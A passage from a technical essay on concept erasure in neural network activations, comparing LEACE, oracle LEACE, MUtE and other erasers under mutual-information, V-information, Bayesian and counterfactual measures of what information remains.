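Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's activations for short biographies, using RLACE, an eraser that learns its projection by competing against a linear classifier. After erasure, linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2% better than always guessing the more common one. They then trained classifiers to distinguish 15 random pairs of professions, whose predictions revealed little about gender. Because RLACE's protection didn't carry over perfectly to new data, two-class classifiers trained specifically to reveal gender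 did reveal more, although less than the unedited activations did.

### Downstream classifiers with more than two classes

The guarantee doesn't extend to downstream classifiers with more than two classes. Ravfogel and colleagues show this with the four clusters from the first section. Clusters in diagonally opposite quadrants share a label, which a linear classifier can't predict. In the simplified version, each cluster is one of the points (±1, ±1).

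A linear classifier with four classes can have the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). At the point (1, 1), its scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so it predicts the first class. At each of the other points, the weight vector in the same quadrant also gives the highest score. The predicted class therefore identifies the quadrant, which determines the label. Each score is a linear function of the activation, so no weighted sum of the four scores predicts the label. Recovering it requires the nonlinear step of choosing the highest score.

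The general theorem covers any data where flat cuts through the origin divide the space into regions and all points in a region share a label. A classifier with one class per region can then reveal the label as reliably as we like. A language model's final layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function, which isn't linear, turns these scores into probabilities. This undermines earlier work's argument that the final layer couldn't recover an erased concept because it is linear.

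To test this on the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained two linear classifiers in sequence. The first sorted the erased activations into between 2 and 64 classes, and the second predicted gender from the result. With four to eight classes, they recovered gender almost perfectly. Together, the two classifiers form a neural network with one hidden unit per class. The classes were learned to reveal gender, not to match professions. So the experiment shows that a linear classifier with a few classes can reveal an erased concept, but it doesn't show that a classifier trained to predict professions would.

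### Erasers that read the label

EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE's software, also describes a variant called oracle LEACE, which uses the true label of each example. For a two-valued label, where $p$ is the probability that $Z=1$, the edited activation is

$$X' = X + (p - Z)\,\delta.$$

If the classes are equally common, this edit adds half the mean difference to every activation in class 0 and subtracts the same amount from every activation in class 1. This makes the class means equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations.

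If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the shift gives them the same distribution and the mutual information falls to zero. For other distributions, the shift can reveal the label. The earlier example subtracted each class's own mean, which is the same shift apart from a constant, and this raised the mutual information from 0.05 bits to 1 bit.

The edit can add information about $Z$ to an activation that contained only the task label. Suppose the activation is a single number equal to $Y$, with the same proportions as in the table of four cases. It carries about 0.278 bits of information about $Z$, only because $Y$ and $Z$ are associated. Its mean is 0.2 when $Z=0$ and 0.8 when $Z=1$, so oracle LEACE adds 0.3 when $Z=0$ and subtracts 0.3 when $Z=1$. The results are 0.3, −0.3, 1.3 and 0.7, as in the last column of that table. Each value identifies both labels, so the mutual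 information with $Z$ rises to 1 bit. Ordinary LEACE would have replaced the number with its mean, leaving 0 bits.

This increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality. Since $X'$ is a function of the pair $(X, Z)$, the inequality only implies that $I(X';Z) \le I(X,Z;Z) = H(Z)$.

In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that a deep network trained from scratch on activations edited with oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than one trained on the original activations. EleutherAI suggests using oracle LEACE mainly with networks whose weights are fixed, since they can't learn to use the traces the edit leaves.

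He and colleagues measured a similar effect on the X-rays. Orthogonalisation, an existing privacy method for medical images, predicts each activation from the sensitive label by linear regression and subtracts the prediction. For a single binary label, this is also oracle LEACE apart from a constant. The table shows how well an MLP given the diagnosis detected the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

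| Encoder | Unedited | After LEACE | After orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.771 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.731 | 0.946 |

The method made the tube easier to detect than in the unedited activations. Part of the mean difference between patients with and without a tube reflects their diagnoses. Subtracting the whole difference from the activations of patients with a tube moves them away from those of patients with the same diagnosis but no tube, as in the one-number example.

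### What a classifier's success or failure shows

By the data processing inequality, an activation contains at least as much information about the label as any classifier score computed from it. If a classifier predicts the label well on new data after erasure, this shows, apart from sampling error, that the activation still contains at least as much information as the score.

An AUROC gives a rough lower bound on mutual information. If a label splits the population evenly, a score with an AUROC of 0.9 must have some threshold that classifies at least 77% of inputs correctly, so it carries at least 0.23 bits about the label. Most CelebA attributes don't split the population evenly, so for them this is only a guide to the size of the bound. The true amount could be much higher, and the arguments about distinct activations suggest that it could even equal the amount before erasure. The fall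 from 0.934 to 0.804 for the chest tube therefore doesn't show that the mutual information fell, because erasure may only have made the label harder to learn from the available examples.

Classifiers can also predict an erased label from something associated with it. Part of the 0.804 probably comes from recognising a pneumothorax and inferring that a tube is likely. This is still information about the tube, but a hospital that has agreed to reveal the diagnosis may care only about information the diagnosis doesn't already give. This is why He and colleagues compared patients with the same diagnosis.

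A failed classifier gives much weaker evidence. With the encoder BiomedCLIP, He and colleagues used validation data to choose between logistic regression and the MLP. Each validation set had at most nine images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few for the comparison they wanted, so they had to choose by performance over the whole population. This sometimes selected the weaker classifier for patients with the same diagnosis. The selected classifiers averaged 0.648 for these patients, compared with 0.731 for the MLP alone.

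*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* shows that how well a concept can be predicted after nonlinear erasure can still depend on the classifier. The paper erased dialect, which it used as a proxy for race, from BERT's activations for tweets. An MLP with four hidden layers then predicted dialect with 52.9% accuracy, close to the 50.1% from always guessing the more common class. But a classifier that looked up the most similar training examples reached 57.3%. For its main results, the paper used an MLP with five hidden layers and kept the highest accuracy from three training runs, because a weaker classifier would make the erasure look better than it was.

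The paper also tested for dependence without training a classifier. It computed HSIC, the kernel-based measure of dependence, between the activations and the labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values arise by chance. On unedited activations, the test detected dependence in all 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. On erased activations, it detected dependence in 0 of 20 samples of 1,000, 4 of 20 samples of 2,000, and 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. Samples of 1,000 tweets were therefore too small for the test to detect the dependence that remained.

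## Which measure should define successful erasure

After LEACE erases an attribute from a network's activations on face photographs, linear classifiers predict the attribute little better than chance, but a small neural network predicts it almost as well as before. The edit succeeded, apart from sampling error, if successful erasure means leaving no usable information for linear classifiers, but it failed if erasure means making the edited activations $PX$ independent of the attribute $Z$, so that $I(PX;Z)=0$. Which standard fits depends mostly on what people or programs will try to predict the attribute from the activations, including the later layers of the same network.

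### The case for usable information

The argument for measuring usable information is that erasure is meant to limit what some reader can do, and every real reader has limited computation and data. Mutual information ignores these limits, so under a standard based on it, an erasure can fail because it leaves information that nobody could ever use. On this view, we should measure what readers with realistic limits can extract.

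The claim about mutual information is correct. Public-key encryption leaves mutual information unchanged, so a standard of zero mutual information would count even strong encryption as no protection. Every reader has limits, but they differ between readers, and whoever erases the concept often doesn't know them. Justifying linear guardedness therefore requires a further premise, that the chosen family $\mathcal{V}$ covers everything the reader in question can do.

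This is the condition in *LEACE* that the family be expressive enough relative to the model, and we can make it exact. Suppose the rest of the network turns the activation into an output $g(X)$, and someone reads that output with classifiers from a family $\mathcal{C}$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every predictor that applies $g$ and then a classifier from $\mathcal{C}$, and both families have the same constant predictors, then

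$$I_{\mathcal{C}}(g(X) \to Z) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z).$$

When the right-hand side is zero, so is the left. With linear classifiers in both places, this works if $g$ is linear.

The later layers of a transformer are not linear, and very little nonlinearity is enough to break the guarantee. In the four-point example after erasure, the surviving coordinate $y$ is 0 or 2 in class 0 and 0.5 or 1.5 in class 1. Two ReLU units can compute $\max(0, y-1) + \max(0, 1-y) = |y-1|$, which is 1 throughout class 0 and 0.5 throughout class 1, so a linear classifier can recover the full bit of class information from their sum.

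Erasing the concept at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing, doesn't close this gap. Scrubbing fits the erasers in order, each on activations that the earlier erasers have changed, so every layer receives linearly guarded input. But a layer can still compute something like $|y-1|$ internally and pass on the result in a form that the next eraser doesn't remove, such as a product with another feature. The paper raises the possibility that a network trained with scrubbing would learn to encode the concept in completely nonlinear ways.

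Linear guardedness doesn't rule out that a network uses an erased concept, but none of this shows that a given network does. The network may never have learned to compute $|y-1|$.

### Objections to relying on a family

The amount of information measured depends on the family of classifiers chosen, so two researchers can report 0 bits and 1 bit for the same activations and both be right. Choosing a larger family than linear classifiers doesn't remove this dependence. According to *LEACE*, earlier nonlinear erasure methods designed to protect against one kernel protected poorly against others.

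A defender of testing erasure with linear classifiers can reply that any claim of protection has to specify an opponent. A result for linear classifiers is at least precise, and others can repeat the measurement with larger families of classifiers. Allowing all functions is also a choice, and it makes the result impossible to estimate from ordinary data. I think this answers the charge that the choice of linear classifiers is arbitrary, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know who will try to recover the concept from the activations.

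Someone who publishes activations also can't take them back when better classifiers or more labelled examples become available. Encryption carries a similar risk, but it relies on mathematical problems that specialists have tried hard and failed to solve. We have no comparable reason to expect a linearly erased label to be hard to extract, and small neural networks already extract such labels from photographs and X-rays. Defining erasure against a larger family of classifiers than today's reader needs gives some margin, which may be enough for a classifier used inside one's own organisation.

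Then there is the problem of overfitting, which can make an estimate of V-information too high. Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, show that this happens even with simple families such as shallow neural networks. Their correction, VI-Growth, subtracts the estimate one gets when the activations and labels are independent:

$$\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}(X' \to Z').$$

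Here $X'$ and $Z'$ are independent but have the same individual distributions as $X$ and $Z$. Shuffling the labels approximates this.

For the earlier sample of 2,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates and random labels, the linear estimate is 1 bit both before and after shuffling, so VI-Growth is correctly 0. But it is also 0 when the labels are real and perfectly predictable, because the estimate before shuffling can't exceed 1 bit.

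Ghosh and Motani therefore compute VI-Growth for increasingly complex families and keep the largest value, called O-VIG. In this example, classifiers restricted to ten coordinates might extract 0.60 bits with the real labels and 0.01 bits with shuffled ones, so the corrected estimate would be at least 0.59 bits. They prove that O-VIG is a lower bound on the true V-information and converges better than the ordinary estimate.

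A lower bound is more useful for showing that an erasure failed than for showing that it worked. The correction can also mislead when the eraser and the estimate use the same sample. After LEACE, the linear estimate on that sample is 0 bits with the real labels and 1 bit with shuffled labels, so VI-Growth is −1 bit, which provides no information about the population.

### The case for independence

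If the erased activation is independent of the label, no classifier that sees only the activation can do better than guessing, whatever computers or methods become available. Near-independence gives weaker protection of the same kind. For example, if a balanced binary label has 0.01 bits of mutual information with the activation, Fano's inequality limits every classifier to about 56% accuracy. Having only 0.01 bits of linearly usable information doesn't guarantee this limit, because a nonlinear classifier may still predict the label perfectly.

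From this point of view, it is a strength that mutual information doesn't depend on how the activations encode the label, because re-encoding the label never counts as erasing it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports an experiment where this matters. It edited activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B to make toxic prompts look non-toxic, then trained new classifiers to detect which prompts had been toxic. One of the edits was MiMiC, an invertible affine map that matches the means and covariances of two classes.

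| Activations | Accuracy at detecting toxic prompts |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.8% |
| After MiMiC | 71.3% |
| After MiMiC, with the map then undone | 84.9% |

The topic of a prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Judged by the second row, MiMiC had removed nearly all the information about toxicity except what the topic predicts. However, anyone who knew MiMiC's map could recover most of the information it removed. The paper's own edit gave 77.1% accuracy in both tests, but it has no inverse formula, so the researchers had no inverse to apply. Someone might still train a network to approximate one.

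A finite sample of distinct activations can't confirm that they are independent of the concept, so the guarantee has to come from how the eraser works. One way to get it is to add noise. Suppose no two activations are more than a distance $D$ apart, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. For two equally common classes, the mutual information is then at most $D^2/(4\sigma^2)$ nats, whatever else is true of the distribution. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so if $\sigma$ is $5D$, the bound is 0.014 bits, and no classifier can identify the class correctly more than about 57% of the time. But the same bound applies to every other balanced two-valued label, so the noise also removes almost all the useful information in the activations.

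*LEACE* conjectures that editing activations to prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept, without destroying the activations, is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose. It reasons that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it, and that the activations might hold the concept in encrypted form. If one does know how the data arose, erasure may be easy. For example, if biographies are generated from a template and a coin flip determines only the pronouns, one could flip the coin again and recompute the activations.

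### What perfect erasure costs

Leaving aside the difficulty of finding a suitable eraser, how much other information does perfect erasure have to destroy? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives a bound. It considers organisations that want to share activations with customers while protecting a sensitive attribute, and asks how much $f(X)$ can still reveal about $X$ if $I(f(X);Z)=0$. The eraser $f$ may be random, but it sees only the activation. The chain rule then gives

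$$I(f(X);X) = I(f(X);Z) + I(f(X);X \mid Z) = I(f(X);X \mid Z) \le H(X \mid Z).$$

Since $H(X \mid Z) = H(X) - I(X;Z)$, perfect erasure must remove at least $I(X;Z)$ bits about the activation, which is the amount of information the activation carried about the label. In the best case, erasure removes nothing else.

With a million equally likely texts, half in each class and each with its own activation, identifying a text takes 19.93 bits. A perfect eraser can keep 18.93 of them by pairing each text in one class with a text in the other and giving both the same output. The paper also shows that an eraser that keeps $u$ bits about the activation $X$ leaves at least $u - H(X \mid Z)$ bits about the label $Z$. LEACE normally leaves all million activations distinct, so it keeps 19.93 bits and must leave 19.93 − 18.93 = 1 bit about the label, which is all the information the label contains.

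The paper assumes that there are finitely many activations and that none occurs in both classes. Text satisfies the first assumption but not always the second, since a biography may not reveal the person's gender. The paper hypothesises that reaching the bound also requires the classes to have the same list of probabilities, perhaps in a different order, as in the million-text example.

This is right for an eraser without randomness. To reach the bound, such an eraser must be one-to-one within each class, so its outputs have the same probabilities as the activations in that class. The outputs can be independent of the concept only if those probabilities match across classes.

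A random eraser can reach the bound without the condition, although the paper says this is impossible. For each class, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into pieces, one per activation, with lengths equal to the activations' probabilities in that class. The eraser outputs a random point from the piece belonging to the activation it receives. The output is uniform in both classes, so it's independent of the label. Someone who knows the label can see which piece the point lies in, so the label and the output together determine the activation. Reaching the bound requires only these two properties.

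Suppose class 0 has two activations with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and class 1 has two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the classes are equally common, a non-random eraser can make its output independent of the class only by sending every activation to one point, which keeps 0 bits. The interval method keeps 0.73 bits, the maximum. The paper's random method maps every class to one common distribution, usually that of one of the classes. The better of the two distributions here would keep 0.55 bits.

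All these figures have a limitation, because $I(f(X);X)$ is as insensitive to encoding as $I(f(X);Z)$. In the million-text example, suppose the texts also describe two professions, equally common in each class. If the eraser pairs texts with the same profession, the output still reveals the profession, which is 1 bit. If it pairs texts at random, half the pairs mix the two professions and only 0.5 bits remain. Both erasers keep 18.93 bits about the text, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the information we want to keep will survive.

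The paper defines success as zero mutual information, but it estimates leakage with V-information, using classifiers trained on the erased activations.

### Nonlinear erasers that aim for independence

*MUtE* is designed to give every class the same distribution. For each class, it builds a one-to-one map that turns the activations into a standard Gaussian by repeatedly rotating them and then stretching each coordinate until its histogram looks like a bell curve. If every class ends up with the same distribution, the erased activations carry no information about the class. New inputs have no labels, so a classifier predicts the class to select the map.

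The theory assumes that this classifier is always right. The paper shows that when the classifier sends some activations through the wrong map, the clouds can't become exactly Gaussian. The theory also assumes that the text activations have been smoothed into a continuous distribution, and I suspect this assumption matters more. On the actual, finite set of texts, a one-to-one map merges nothing within a class, and two texts from different classes merge only if their mapped activations agree in every coordinate. Erasure therefore probably leaves the exact mutual information between the text activations and the label unchanged, as with LEACE. *MUtE* removes information that a reader could extract by assuming that nearby activations have similar labels. Most real classifiers depend on that assumption, so this can be valuable protection.

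The same reservation applies to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Its encoder turns each activation into a code, and training penalises both the decoder's reconstruction error and the dependence between code and label, measured by HSIC. The paper proves that a code with perfect reconstruction and exact independence keeps $H(X \mid Z)$ bits of information about the activation, the most that any independent code can keep.

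The proof assumes that the activation is a one-to-one function of the label and one other variable that is independent of the label. These assumptions imply that the classes have the same list of probabilities, the condition from the previous section. Real text is unlikely to satisfy these assumptions, since professions, for example, are associated with gender. In a simulation, the researchers made a four-valued label depend increasingly on one of three hidden variables. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the label from the code stayed near the chance level of 25%. The code kept the two unrelated variables and gradually lost the third, as one would expect.

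The paper acknowledges that its theorem describes a code that meets the conditions but doesn't guarantee that training will find one, so the evidence for the trained codes comes from tests. On BERT's activations for biographies, an MLP predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. Three other types of classifier predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy. Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator, a competing nonlinear eraser, at a similar level of gender leakage. *MUtE* used only MLPs to look for leakage, and in its own test on these biographies, profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.2%.

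Such tests can show that several kinds of classifier gain little when trained on the available data, but they can't establish independence. The HSIC test on tweets detected dependence more often as the samples grew. The same happened in a second set of tweets, where the test detected dependence in 0 of 20 samples of 1,000 and 10 of 20 samples of 5,000. Some dependence therefore remained, although the erasure was substantial and reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67.

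### A reader with limited data

V-information limits the predictors a reader may use, but assumes that the reader can find the best one. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the reader's data instead. Their reader starts with a family of predictors and a prior, meaning initial beliefs about which predictors are likely to be right, and updates these beliefs on a labelled dataset $D$. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in the reader's expected log loss from seeing the activation:

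$$I_\theta(X \to Z \mid D) = H_\theta(Z \mid D) - H_\theta(Z \mid X, D).$$

The subscript $\theta$ marks the reader's beliefs, but the average loss is over the true distribution.

This handles lookup tables well. In the earlier example of a trillion texts with permanent coin-flip labels, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reader keeps a separate tally for each text and starts each one at even odds, seeing a text once raises the probability it gives the correct label from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.415 bits. A reader who has seen a million of the texts gains only about 0.0000004 bits, averaged over all trillion texts. With unlimited data, the average would rise to the full bit.

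Under technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information approaches Shannon's mutual information as the dataset grows if the model family contains the true distribution, and V-information if it doesn't. It doesn't obey the data processing inequality, and it can be negative. For example, if two fair coins are independent but the reader believes they match two times out of three, seeing one coin makes the reader's predictions of the other worse by 0.085 bits.

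Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values in practice. They trained probes on datasets ranging from one example to a whole annotated corpus. With little data, probes using activations from BERT and similar models overfitted, so they predicted English grammatical relations less well than was possible without activations. The simpler fastText vectors improved predictions with relatively few examples.

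A curve like this, measured before and after erasure, would show how many labelled examples a reader needs to recover the concept. That number would matter in practice to a hospital whose recipients have a few hundred labelled X-rays. But it depends on the prior, and if the prior favours small weights, it also depends on the scale of the activations.

### Separating a concept from its correlates

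Both main standards concern what can be learned from activations. Someone who studies how a network works may instead want to know which part of the activation the network uses for a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that zero mutual information is the wrong target for this purpose.

In their example, a language has two verbs, and the activation has one coordinate for the verb and another for its number, singular or plural. "Go" occurs with probability 0.7 and is always singular, while "walk" is always plural. Deleting the number coordinate is clearly the right edit. But the verb still determines the number, so all 0.88 bits of information about the number remain. Reducing this to zero would require deleting the verb coordinate as well.

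They solve this by changing the distribution. They split each activation into the part to be deleted and the part to be kept, then recombine parts from independently drawn inputs. The language model predicts the next word from the recombined activation, and they check whether it gives singular or plural forms higher probability. They call the resulting quantity counterfactual mutual information. In the example, the kept part now carries 0 bits about grammatical number, which is the correct value.

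Guerner and colleagues require the kept part to carry no information about the concept and the deleted part to carry all of it. Once the concept is fixed, the deleted part should carry no further information about the next word, and the kept part should retain all the remaining information about that word. They object to V-information because it depends on an extra classifier, and they use the language model's own predictions instead.

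By this measure, LEACE removed 78% of the information about verb number in GPT-2 Large and 76% in Llama 2. The average across all concepts and models tested was 64%, and the deleted part alone carried only 50%. Guerner and colleagues couldn't tell whether LEACE had picked up correlated features or the models encode these concepts nonlinearly. There may also be no text that produces the recombined activations, and a network's response to them may not match its ordinary behaviour.

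### Matching the measure to the purpose

Independence from the concept is the right goal for activations that will go to unknown parties, because nobody can list the recipients or recall the data. Counterfactual mutual information is a bad guide here, since a recipient can infer a verb's number from the verb itself, whether or not the language model does. A guarantee has to come from noise, a known data-generating process, or releasing less. For example, a hospital could share a predicted diagnosis instead of the activations and accept whatever the diagnosis reveals about treatment. Without a guarantee, the best the hospital can do is attack its own release with strong classifiers and plenty of labelled data, and test within groups that recipients can identify.

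Limiting the information in a known linear classifier's output is much easier. If its weights are fixed, that information can be measured directly. Suppose the classifier approves 60% of men and 50% of women, in equal numbers. Its decision then carries 0.007 bits about gender, and a few thousand cases are enough to estimate that well. If someone will refit the classifier after erasure, zero linearly usable information is a sensible requirement. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to every linear predictor having the same average output in each class. Approval rates can still differ, because they depend on how many people score above a threshold, not on the average score.

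Finding out whether a network uses a concept requires looking at the network's behaviour, and neither standard can replace that. *LEACE* erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. The effect on BERT's predictions was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although earlier work had found that linear probes predict part of speech best from earlier layers. Erasure therefore did not do the most damage in the layers with the most linearly usable information, possibly because later layers rebuilt what the early erasures removed.

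A large rise in loss can also mislead. When *LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from every layer of the language model Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte. A baseline that uses only token frequencies scores 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information alone can't push the loss of a good predictor above that baseline, so some of the damage must come from feeding the model's fixed weights activations they weren't trained to process. Deleting random subspaces of the same size raised the loss only to 0.66, so that control doesn't reproduce the damage.
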